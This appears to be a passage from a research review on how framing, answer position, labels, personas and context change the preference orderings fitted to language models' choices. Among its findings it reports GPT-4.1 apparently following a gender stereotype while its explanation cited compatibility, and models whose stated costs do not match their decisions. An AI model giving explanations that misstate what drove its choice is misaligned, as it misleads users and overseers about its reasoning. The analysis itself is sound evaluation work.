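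### Predicting choices within a frame and across frames

A researcher can separate these cases by fitting utilities to a model's choices in one frame, then using them to predict held-out choices in the same frame and in another. In this invented example, three models choose between 30 holiday destinations under two wordings.

| Invented model | Accuracy, same wording | Accuracy, other wording | Likely explanation |
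|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.95 | 0.70 | Each wording has its own ordering |
| Q | 0.80 | 0.80 | Noise that has nothing to do with the wording |
| R | 0.80 | 0.70 | Both |

Accuracy here is the share of single answers that the utilities predict correctly, because majorities over many repeats would hide most of the noise. Suppose a model follows the ordering for the current wording with probability a on every pair, and the two wordings' orderings disagree on a share d of pairs. Utilities fitted to one wording then predict answers to the other with accuracy a − d(2a − 1). Solving for d gives 28% for model P and 17% for model R. The true shares are probably higher, because answers are noisiest on pairs with similar utilities, and a new wording is also most likely to reverse those pairs.

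A constant position bias can look like a change in the preference ordering. Suppose the prompts always list the destinations alphabetically, and the second wording makes the model favor the first option more strongly. Utilities fitted to the first wording will then predict choices in the second less accurately, even though the preference ordering is the same. To check for this, researchers should ask about every pair in both orders, fit a bonus for the first position along with the utilities, and re-estimate only that bonus in the new wording. If this restores the accuracy, only the bias has changed.

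Model Q's result would rule out only the wording as the cause of its inconsistent choices. It wouldn't prove that the model has one noisy ordering, because a model that switches between orderings with no visible trigger could also be equally predictable in both wordings.

### The pull of the first option

Buchanan and Foster measured position bias in seven open-weight models by showing each pair of investments in both orders. When one investment had both a higher return and a lower risk, position never decided the choice in 1,260 comparisons. Position decided 14% of choices when the higher return came with a higher risk, and 42% when the models' fitted utilities for the two investments were equal. A fixed bonus for one position would produce this pattern.

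However, the position bonus is not fixed in every model. For Llama 3.1 70B, it was 0.59 on the log-odds scale in one set of pairs and averaged 0.56 in random sets, and it hardly varied with the difficulty of the choice. For Qwen 3 8B, it was +0.30 in the first set and −0.99 in the random ones, so which position the model favoured depended on the investments. Subtracting a single constant could therefore correct for the bonus in Llama's answers but not in Qwen's.

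The bias toward one letter also depends on the wording. When the two investments were identical, Gemma 2 9B gave its favoured letter about 60% of the probability in the original wording, 76% in a compact layout and 91% in a third version. A correction estimated under one wording may therefore fail under another. The same problem could affect Wasson and colleagues' finding that reversing the vignettes changed the ranking or the cycles in 26 of 30 sets.

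Position bias was stronger in all four models that Buchanan and Foster asked to explain themselves before answering. For Llama 3.1 8B, coming first was worth as much as 4.5 percentage points of expected return without an explanation and 14.4 points with one. Wang and colleagues found weaker position biases in reasoning models. The results may differ because training a model to reason has a different effect from prompting it to explain itself.

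### New labels and reversed moral choices

In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) repeated an experiment by Takemoto that put Moral Machine dilemmas to language models. When they changed the labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", the apparent preferences of Meta's Llama 2 7B reversed on almost every dimension, including age, gender and fitness.

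A label bias explains most of this apparent second moral ordering. With the new labels, the model chose "(B)" almost every time it gave a valid answer. Takemoto's program had also distributed the victims unevenly. In 76% of the dilemmas about age, choosing the first case spared the older people and choosing the second spared the younger people. A model that ignored the people and always picked one label would therefore seem to have a strong preference about age, and that preference would seem to reverse if the model switched to the other label.

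Oh and Demberg then balanced the dilemmas and tested four models with 16 versions of the prompt. The table gives the share of choices that differed from those under the original prompt, and the share that were the same under all 16 versions.

| Change to the prompt | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the labels, leave the cases in place | 65% | 10% | 39% | 37% |
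| Swap the cases, leave the labels in place | 52% | 78% | 43% | 19% |
| Use "(A)" and "(B)" | 53% | 38% | 36% | 20% |
| Separate the sections with double bars | 25% | 12% | 28% | 11% |
| *Same choice under all 16 versions* | 0% | 0.01% | 1.3% | 12.6% |

Mistral's choices changed mostly when the cases traded places, which fits a preference for a position better than the preference for a particular label that Oh and Demberg propose. A label preference would have changed the chosen case whether the labels or the cases were swapped. The Llama 2 7B results also reflect a uniform bias and are no evidence of a new ordering. One version of the prompt changed 97% of the choices, because the model mostly picked "Case 1" originally and always picked "(B)" in the new version.

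Llama 3.1 70B is harder to classify. Oh and Demberg sampled its answers at a temperature of 0.6, so some choices would have changed even if they had repeated the original prompt, and the flip rates include no baseline for this. The 11% flip rate for new separators may be mostly sampling noise, which would leave roughly nine percentage points as the effect of the new labels.

The share of choices that stayed the same across all 16 versions also exaggerates the model's instability. If each of the 15 changes had independently reversed 21% of choices, the average for this model, only about 3% would have stayed the same, but 12.6% did. The reversals must therefore cluster in certain dilemmas. The model was most consistent about saving more lives and saving humans over pets. The clustering could come from close calls that any change can reverse, or from several orderings that agree about numbers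 and species but disagree about the rest, and flip rates can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Paraphrases

Mazeika and colleagues come closer to comparing orderings, because they refitted the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini after each change. They translated the questions into six other languages, altered the capitalisation, punctuation and spacing, added typos, and reworded the question. They also tried other labels for the options, such as "Red" and "Blue", and put the question after long extracts from programming tasks. They report high correlations between the utilities fitted to the different versions.

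Two sets of utilities can be highly correlated and still rank many pairs of options in opposite orders. If the utilities are normally distributed and their correlation is r, this happens for a random pair with probability arccos(r)/π.

| Correlation between two sets of utilities | Pairs in opposite order |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 4.5% |
| 0.95 | 10% |
| 0.90 | 14% |

For comparison, GPT-4o's fitted utilities mispredicted 8% of held-out pairs within a single wording. Mazeika and colleagues compare their correlations with those of randomly generated utilities, which any real agreement will beat. A better benchmark would be the correlation between two separate fits to the same wording, since sampling noise alone lowers it. The closest they come to this is comparing fits at different temperatures, where the correlation was above 0.99. Their results rule out very different orderings for most pairs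 in these two related models, but give little evidence about close pairs.

Buchanan and Foster's results on investments are better evidence of reordering. They fitted their utility formula separately for each of three wordings. In the formula, an investment's utility is its expected return minus β times the sum of its variance and its squared return, so a higher β means more aversion to risk. The formula explained between 75% and 98% of the variation in the log-odds, depending on the model and wording. The table gives β for four of the seven models.

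| Model | Original wording | Compact layout | Neutral synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0045 | 0.0044 | 0.0050 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.0048 | 0.0050 | 0.0032 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.0033 | 0.0039 | 0.0021 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0091 | 0.0002 | 0.0058 |

These differences are large enough to reverse choices. For example, suppose one investment has an expected return of 4% with a standard deviation of 10%, and a riskier one has an expected return of 13% with a standard deviation of 55%. According to the fitted formulas, Qwen 3 14B would choose the safer investment 68% of the time in the original wording and 83% in the compact layout, but 18% with the neutral synonyms (such as "select" for "choose").

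Sampling noise can't explain this difference because the probabilities are exact, and position bias can't explain it because combining both orders removed that bias. Some of the difference may come from the formula's imperfect fit. Still, this is the clearest case here of a reproducible ordering that is specific to a frame. But Gemma 4's ordering barely changed, and no wording made any model prefer an investment that was worse in both respects. Buchanan and Foster don't report how well the utilities from one wording predict choices under another, but their data would allow the calculation.

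### "Should" and "should not"

Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Syntactic Framing Fragility*, asked 23 models whether they agreed with statements about 14 dilemmas, such as whether parents should rob a store to pay for their daughter's surgery. Each dilemma had four statements, two of them negative, and most models answered each statement 30 times. Elkins and Chun counted both agreement with "They should rob the store" and disagreement with "They should not rob the store" as endorsing the robbery. Within a dilemma, the highest and lowest endorsement rates differed by 53 percentage points on average. The gap was 79 points for small open-source models and about 40 for commercial ones.

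Converting the endorsement rates back into answers reveals much of the cause. The table shows how often the models answered "disagree".

| Statement | Small open-source models | US commercial models | Chinese commercial models |
|---|---|---|---|
| They should do it | 71% | 75% | 69% |
| They should not do it | 80% | 40% | 27% |
| They should pursue the goal even if it means doing it | 54% | 66% | 66% |
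| They should not pursue the goal if it means doing it | 97% | 61% | 49% |

If a model treats the negative statement as the exact opposite of the positive one, the first two rows add up to 100%, and so do the last two. For the small models both sums are 151%, so they tend strongly to answer "disagree" whatever the statement. The Chinese models' sums are 96% and 115%. The small model OLMo 3 7B had an average gap of 100 points, which is what a model would get by answering "disagree" to everything.

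Someone who thinks an act is permissible but not required can consistently reject both "They should do it" and "They should not do it". The two statements are therefore not quite frames of the same question, and some of the apparent bias may be a reasonable moral position.

Sampling noise accounts for a smaller part of the gap. With 30 answers per statement, a model evenly split on every statement would show a gap of about 19 points by chance, far below the average of 53. In a check on three models, lowering the temperature to zero raised the average gap from 67 to 80 points. The increase means little, because with one answer per statement every gap must be either 0 or 100. But the gaps clearly didn't depend on random draws.

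If answers differ between statements only because of a bias towards "disagree", subtracting that bias would leave the 14 dilemmas in the same order of endorsement under every statement. The averages that Elkins and Chun report can't show whether the order changed, because they combine the dilemmas. Checking this would require the endorsement rate for each dilemma under each statement.

### Refusals and points of view

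Some ways of wording a question change whether a model answers at all. In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) asked four OpenAI models about diverting a runaway trolley towards fewer people and about pushing a person off a footbridge to stop the trolley. The original prompt named the problem without describing it and asked "Should I pull the lever?" Other versions reversed the order of "Yes or No", described the scene, or asked whether the act was morally permissible. Each model received each version 100 times.

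GPT-4o approved of diverting the trolley in 14% of its responses to the original prompt, 100% when the prompt described the scene, and 99% when the prompt asked about permissibility. Himmelreich attributes the low figure to refusals and evasive answers, which made up 69% of the original responses. But only 14% of the original responses were a clear yes and 17% a clear no, so discarding the rest would raise approval only to 45%. Either the refusals and evasive answers mostly replaced answers that would have been yes, or the new wordings also changed the judgement. Asking whether an act is permissible also differs from asking for advice, so that version changes the question as well as its wording.

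In all 16 combinations of model and wording, the model approved of diverting the trolley more often than of pushing the person, so the order of the two acts never changed. Rewording seems to have moved the threshold for saying yes by different amounts in different models. This is a weak test of an ordering, though, because most people also judge the two acts very differently.

Buchanan and Foster track non-answers with a completeness index, the share of probability a model gives to the permitted letters. Most models scored close to 1 in every wording, but Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.76 in two wordings and 0.67 in the third. Some of the remaining probability may have gone to formatting symbols rather than refusals. Either way, a fitted ordering describes only the answers the model gives in the requested form, so a wording that changes which questions get such answers can change the fit.

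Himmelreich also found that GPT-4o's answers changed over time, even with the same prompt and model version. The model approved of diverting the trolley in 30% of 1,000 answers on 5 March 2026, but in 14% of 100 answers nine days later. A researcher who tested each wording on a different day could mistake this drift for a framing effect, so the wordings need to alternate within a session.

van Nuenen (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, separates instability from framing more directly. The study collected 129,156 judgments from four models and repeated questions three times to measure how consistent each model was with itself. Self-consistency predicted how often a judgment flipped under other changes, with correlations from 0.37 to 0.71, so much of the flipping happened where the answers were already unstable. However, 37.9% of the dilemmas withstood superficial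 changes and flipped when the point of view changed. Random scatter is a poor explanation for those. A new narrator may also give the model reason to believe a different side of the story, which would make this more than a frame. And since these are verdicts on separate dilemmas, a flip could come from a general tendency to side with the narrator as easily as from a new ordering.

### Numbers, ratings and choices

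*Randomness, Not Representation* tested five models on 180 survey questions, listing the answers in ascending or descending order and asking for replies as a number or in words. These changes often moved the average answer by more than the standard deviation between countries in human answers to the same survey, which is 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. The temperature was zero, so sampling noise probably explains little of this. A habit of choosing the first answer or a low number would be enough to move the averages, and the averages don't show whether the ranking of the questions also changed.

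A second experiment used pairs of cover letters that differed in cultural tone, such as individualist or collectivist. The models either compared the two letters or rated each one separately. The two formats gave significantly different results on three of six cultural dimensions, and the separate ratings were closer to neutral. This shift could shrink the differences between letters without reversing any preference. The largest effect of asking for reasons before the rating was more than four times the largest effect of changing the format, but both are averages over many letters, so they don't show whether the preferred letter changed in any particular pair. Researchers could find out whether the format produces its own ordering by counting the pairs in which the preferred letter changed and checking whether the same pairs changed in a second run.

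Chawla and colleagues have data that would support the full comparison. Two of their four wordings assigned no role, so one could fit utilities to choices under one of these and predict choices under the other without asking new questions. This would show whether the orderings differ, but predicting answers under a third wording would also require a pattern in how wording affects the ordering. If every paraphrase had its own ordering and there were no such pattern, a rerun would reproduce each ordering perfectly, but anyone facing a new wording would have to treat the differences as noise.

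## Whether roles, languages and tasks bring out different orderings

A new role or task changes more than the wording of a question. A model playing a mathematician should choose an algebra problem over a love story, and one playing a novelist should choose the love story, so neither choice is an error. The model may be imitating the character in the prompt, its own ranking may have shifted, or the prompt may contain facts that would also change a sensible person's answer. Any of these could produce an ordering tied to a context. Such an ordering helps predict the model's choices only if it stays consistent within the context, returns when the context does, and covers items that haven't been tested.

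### Separate utilities for seven personas

*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* comes close to directly testing whether roles bring out different orderings. The researchers had Google's Gemma 3 27B choose which of two tasks to complete, from a pool of 6,000 that ranged from competition mathematics to requests for help with crimes. The model chose with no assigned role and in six roles: a mathematician, a power-hungry strategist, a contrarian, a slacker, a sadist (the "evil" persona) and Aura, an AI that believes it has experiences. The researchers fitted Thurstonian utilities separately to the choices from each condition. The last column below assumes normally distributed utilities.

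| Two sets of utilities | Correlation | Pairs in opposite order |
|---|---|---|
| No role, and "You are a helpful assistant" | 0.975 | 7% |
| Mathematician and strategist | 0.51 | 33% |
| No role and evil | −0.15 | 55% |
| Slacker and evil | −0.27 | 59% |

The comparison in the top row, made on 200 tasks, is a useful benchmark because a prompt that hardly changes the role gives almost the same ranking, so the default ordering is repeatable. No two of the seven personas' rankings correlate above 0.51. Noise in the fit could explain differences this large only if the six added personas answer far more erratically than the default one. The researchers measured the personas on 500 tasks before the main experiment, so correlating the two measurements over any shared tasks would show whether each persona's ordering is repeatable too.

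The default ordering also extends to new items. A linear probe trained on the model's activations predicted the utilities of unseen tasks with a correlation of 0.87, and of tasks on unseen topics with 0.83. Probes can also predict the utilities of new personas, though less accurately. With 2,000 training tasks, a probe trained on one persona predicted another's utilities with an average correlation of 0.49, and a probe trained on four personas reached 0.71. But the probe needs activations recorded while the model is playing the new persona, so it can't make these predictions from the persona's description alone.

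### One scale or seven rankings

The probes also give some evidence of how Gemma produces these orderings. If the probe trained on default choices had learned only the default ranking, its predictions for the evil persona should have correlated at about −0.15 with that persona's utilities. The actual correlation was +0.24. In all 42 combinations of a training persona and a different test persona, the correlation was similarly higher than the training persona's ranking alone would predict.

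The researchers then added the probe's direction to the activations for one task and subtracted it from those for the other. Across the six added personas, reversing the sign of this change raised the share of choices for a task from about 5% to 95%. The change could even make the evil persona choose a harmless task, so the direction does not simply make the model obey its persona prompt.

The model seems more likely to have one scale, on which the scores change with the persona, than seven stored rankings. If so, it has no fixed number of orderings, because any new persona could bring out another. The number of orderings a researcher finds would then depend mostly on which prompts they tried.

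The evidence for a shared scale has limits. Removing the direction from Gemma's activations left 98% to 99% of choices unchanged, so the model can choose without it. In the much larger Qwen 3.5 122B, a probe predicted utilities even better, but steering moved choices by only about 6 percentage points. When the researchers trained a sadistic character into Qwen's weights instead of describing it in a prompt, probes failed to transfer between that character and the default one, with correlations of −0.10 and 0.05. The shared scale may be a feature of smaller models, or of roles that come from a prompt.

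The probes' errors leaned towards the ranking of whichever persona had supplied the training data. After allowing for that, they leaned no more towards the default assistant's ranking than towards those of the mathematician, Aura or the strategist. Some people think of personas as masks worn by a single agent with its own preferences. If the assistant's ranking lay beneath every persona, the errors should have leaned towards it. A linear probe could miss a hidden ranking, but this result gives no reason to believe in one.

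A model can also drop its assigned role. In one transcript, Gemma was given the evil prompt and asked what makes a life meaningful, but it refused to play the role and recommended empathy and growth. If this also happened during the task choices, the utilities fitted to the evil persona average over two characters. Inconsistency within a role could then come from the model switching in and out of it.

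### Values and biographies

How much a persona changes the ordering seems to depend on what its description contains. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) gave models a rule such as "You only care about fairness between players" and had them play simple money-sharing games 100 times each. The choices consistently followed the rule. But the prompt had already stated how to rank the options, so this mainly shows that the models could follow an instruction.

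In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) used 60 fictional people from an Nvidia dataset. One is a 54-year-old secretary in Dallas who has a competitive streak and mentors younger colleagues, but nothing in her description determines how she would divide a pot of money. These personas had less effect on the models' sharing than disguising the game, for example as a currency exchange, or adding control vectors, which push a model's activations towards a concept. We should expect weak effects from biographies and strong effects from stated values if models imitate the character as described and fall back on their usual answer where the description gives no guidance.

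A harder test is to state a persona's priorities and leave the model to work out what they imply. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, wrote 24 such profiles and gave them to Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. Each model played three games about shared resources with a scripted partner, in 500 scenarios per game. Apart from a constant scale factor, the utility of an outcome is

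U = m[(1 − a)X + aY] − q|X − Y| + vE,

where X is the player's own earnings, Y the partner's and E the effect on the environment. The weights m, q and v stand for money, equality and the environment, and their sizes add up to 1. The number a is the share of the money weight that goes to the partner's earnings.

Suppose one outcome gives the player 14, the partner 6 and the environment 0, and another gives 9, 9 and 4. Under a purely selfish profile (m = 1, a = 0), the outcomes score 14 and 9. Under a profile that weights the player's own money, equality and the environment equally, they score 2 and 4.3, so the two profiles rank the outcomes in opposite orders.

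Abels and colleagues estimated these weights together with several kinds of imperfect choice, including random lapses, a habit of repeating the last move and a failure to look beyond the current round. Without this step, a short-sighted player who contributes little would look selfish. Fits from one game helped predict choices in the others, but preferences estimated from 15 standard choice tasks did not consistently predict play in the games. The fitted weights broadly followed the persona instructions but varied between games and models.

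So the preferences carry over to new situations, at least among similar games, though the task still shifts them. Tying the ordering to the persona also requires showing that the weights fitted to an environmentalist in one game predict the same persona's choices in another game better than a selfish persona's weights do. Otherwise, the successful predictions could come from habits that all the personas share.

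### Playing a part and giving advice

Cook and colleagues also varied whom the model was deciding for. In their dictator game, Player A offers Player B a share of a pot and keeps everything if B refuses, so a selfish Player A should offer nothing. The model either advised Player A, played the game directly against the user, or took the role of Player A in a story about two players. The table gives the average offers implied by their regressions for prompts that did not ask for a reason.

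| Model | Adviser | Playing against the user | Playing Player A in a story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 1% | 46% | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2% | 20% | 2% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1% | 16% | 44% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 6% | 29% | 51% |
| Phi 4 | 52% | 54% | 45% |
| Gemma 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

For Scout and the two Mistral Small models, the prompt's features explained 85% to 90% of the variation in offers. The offers therefore differed a lot between perspectives and little within each one, as expected if each perspective has its own ordering. The size of the pot made almost no difference.

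The inequality-aversion model that Cook and colleagues fitted shows why this is more than a change in generosity. For an offer p of up to half the pot, the value to the player is

v(p) = (1 − p) − α(1 − 2p),

where α measures dislike of getting more than the other player. Raising p changes the value at a rate of 2α − 1. If α is above ½, an even split is best and an offer of nothing is worst, and if α is below ½, the ranking of all these offers reverses. No single α can make Scout's best offer zero as an adviser and close to half as a player.

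A control game rules out a general tendency to suggest low numbers when the model gives advice. In this version the other player chooses which share to take, so even a selfish player should split the pot equally. All the models with reported results offered close to half, and the perspective changed their offers by at most about 4 percentage points.

The advisers' low offers are easy to defend, since an adviser's job is to serve the client. The difference between the two playing conditions is harder to justify. Mistral Small 3.1 offered a stranger in a story almost three times as much as it offered the user, while Maverick did the reverse. A reasonable person might offer different amounts to different recipients, but it is not clear why the two models' offers should change in opposite directions.

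The models' preferences were less stable in a longer task. When Cook and colleagues had the models accept or reject a series of job offers, a fixed degree of patience explained the choices less well, and steering was less reliable.

### Language as a cultural cue

Language could work like a persona, so that Japanese text might lead a model to answer as someone in Japan would. Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini stayed highly correlated across translations, which is some evidence against a separate ordering for each language. But their list includes many outcomes, such as asteroid impacts, that people everywhere would rank similarly.

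A cultural ordering should appear on questions that divide speakers of the two languages, such as whether to move away from ageing parents for a better job. Researchers could fit utilities to a model's answers to such questions in Japanese, in English, and in English with an instruction to answer as a person living in Japan. If the Japanese results matched those with the instruction and differed from those in English without it, language would be acting as a cue to a character. If the Japanese results differed from both English versions, and those two matched, translation or weaker comprehension would be a likelier cause.

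### General principles and concrete cases

People often endorse a principle and then depart from it in a particular case. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, looked for this in language models with 23 general questions, each in ten paraphrases, and several concrete cases for each question. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave neutral answers to 84% of the general questions on average, so they analysed only GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The share of answers favouring a principle differed between the general and concrete questions by an average of 37 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 36 for Gemini. These are some of GPT-4.1's answers:

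| General question | Case that fits the answer | Case that departs from it |
|---|---|---|
| May one sacrifice one life to save five? *Yes* | A car should hit one person to spare five | A car should not hit two people to spare five |
| Should pay depend on contribution? *Yes* | A weaker colleague who wants equal bonuses is after money | "You" want equal bonuses because performance is hard to measure |
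| Do people put looks above money in a partner? *Yes* | "Peter" picks the more attractive woman | "Kate" picks the richer man |

Most of these departures are not contradictions. Someone can accept one death to save five people and still refuse to cause two deaths. The bonus cases are about a person's motives, which the principle about pay does not settle. The question about looks concerns people in general, and GPT-4.1 may have predicted what a typical Kate would choose. If so, it was imitating a stereotype, and its explanation obscured this by citing compatibility instead of gender.

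The averages also include some noise. If a model tossed a coin for every question, ten general answers and three concrete ones would differ by about 27 percentage points on average. GPT-4.1's answers are probably much steadier than that, but the study has no baseline from repeated questions. The averages don't show whether the concrete choices form their own ordering either, because different cases offer different options.

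Gu and colleagues started a new conversation for each question because models that have just stated a principle tend to stick to it. Having that principle in the context may be enough to close some of the gap.

### Trade-offs in medical decisions

Yamin, Tang and colleagues fitted trade-offs to many decisions of the same kind, which allows a better test of consistency (*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, 2026). They gave GPT-5 (with minimal and high reasoning), DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout evidence about patients in four areas of medicine. Each model estimated the probability of a disease in one conversation, and in another it diagnosed the disease, ruled it out or deferred the decision.

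Yamin and colleagues used these answers to estimate the relative losses from a false alarm, a missed disease and a deferral. Suppose the losses are 1, 4 and 0.5, and the probability of disease is 30%. The expected loss is 0.7 for a diagnosis, 1.2 for ruling the disease out and 0.5 for deferring, so the model should defer. At 60%, the expected loss of a diagnosis falls to 0.4, making it the best choice. The table shows how often the models' decisions matched the best choice under different sets of losses.

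| Model | Costs the model reported | Costs fitted to its decisions | Fitted costs, with its own probability in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |

The comparison favors the fitted costs, because they were estimated from the decisions they are meant to explain. Some models also deferred almost every time in some areas, which makes their decisions easy to match. Even so, the costs the models reported were poor guides to their decisions. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning followed its stated costs less often than it would have by choosing randomly among the three actions.

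The last column is the most relevant to context. The researchers copied the model's own probability estimate into the prompt, which added no medical facts, but the models became more decisive and the fitted cost of deferring rose relative to that of a false alarm. This shift is therefore hard to explain as a sensible response to new evidence. The trade-off is fairly consistent within each prompt but differs between the two, which supports orderings tied to contexts. However, the models may not have estimated any probability when the prompt didn't supply one, in which case the costs fitted to the original prompt may not describe a trade-off.

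Stating the desired costs in the prompt usually moved the models' trade-offs in the right direction, but GPT-5's moved the wrong way in 12.5% of settings with high reasoning and 25% with minimal reasoning. Yamin and colleagues predicted the benefit of each instruction by assuming that the model would adopt the stated costs exactly. Those predictions had a correlation of 0.56 with the actual benefits. The correlation rose to 0.91 when they used costs fitted to the decisions made after the instruction, but those decisions aren't available when making a forecast.

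### Preferred outcomes as incentives

A ranking may describe a model's choices well without influencing anything else it does. Zhou and Ackerman tested this with the utilities they had fitted to seven models, which predicted held-out choices well. They asked each model to write a competition entry, which could be an essay, a grant abstract, a report on a technical failure or a translation. They promised that if the entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome from either the top or the bottom third of that model's own ranking. Three language models then judged pairs of entries without seeing the promised outcomes. Zhou and Ackerman also used this method to test other changes to the prompt. The table leaves out ties.

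| Comparison | Wins for the entry named first |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Plea for maximum effort against no plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The 95% interval for the high-ranked outcomes runs from 48.7% to 53.6%, so any average effect must be small. Neither larger gaps in utility nor letting the models reason before writing essays helped. The other comparisons show that the models could write better and that the judges could tell the difference. Harmful outcomes made the entries worse, so the models did not entirely ignore what the sponsor would fund.

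Zhou and Ackerman conclude that the fitted preferences do not motivate the models. That is a fair reading for these writing tasks, but it does not show that the models have a different ordering when they work. If effort followed a ranking unrelated to the one in the choices, high-ranked outcomes would still win about half the time. The existing entries could reveal such a ranking if certain outcomes repeatedly led to better writing. An assistant could also reasonably do equally good work whatever the prize and still prefer one prize to another when asked.

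Other kinds of behaviour may follow preferences more closely. According to Zhou and Ackerman, Slama and colleagues (2026) found that models' preferences matched their donation advice and their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. The models in Wang and colleagues' study were also somewhat consistent in choosing tasks that they then had to do. A fitted ranking therefore probably predicts what a model will pick, recommend or refuse better than it predicts how well the model will perform a task.
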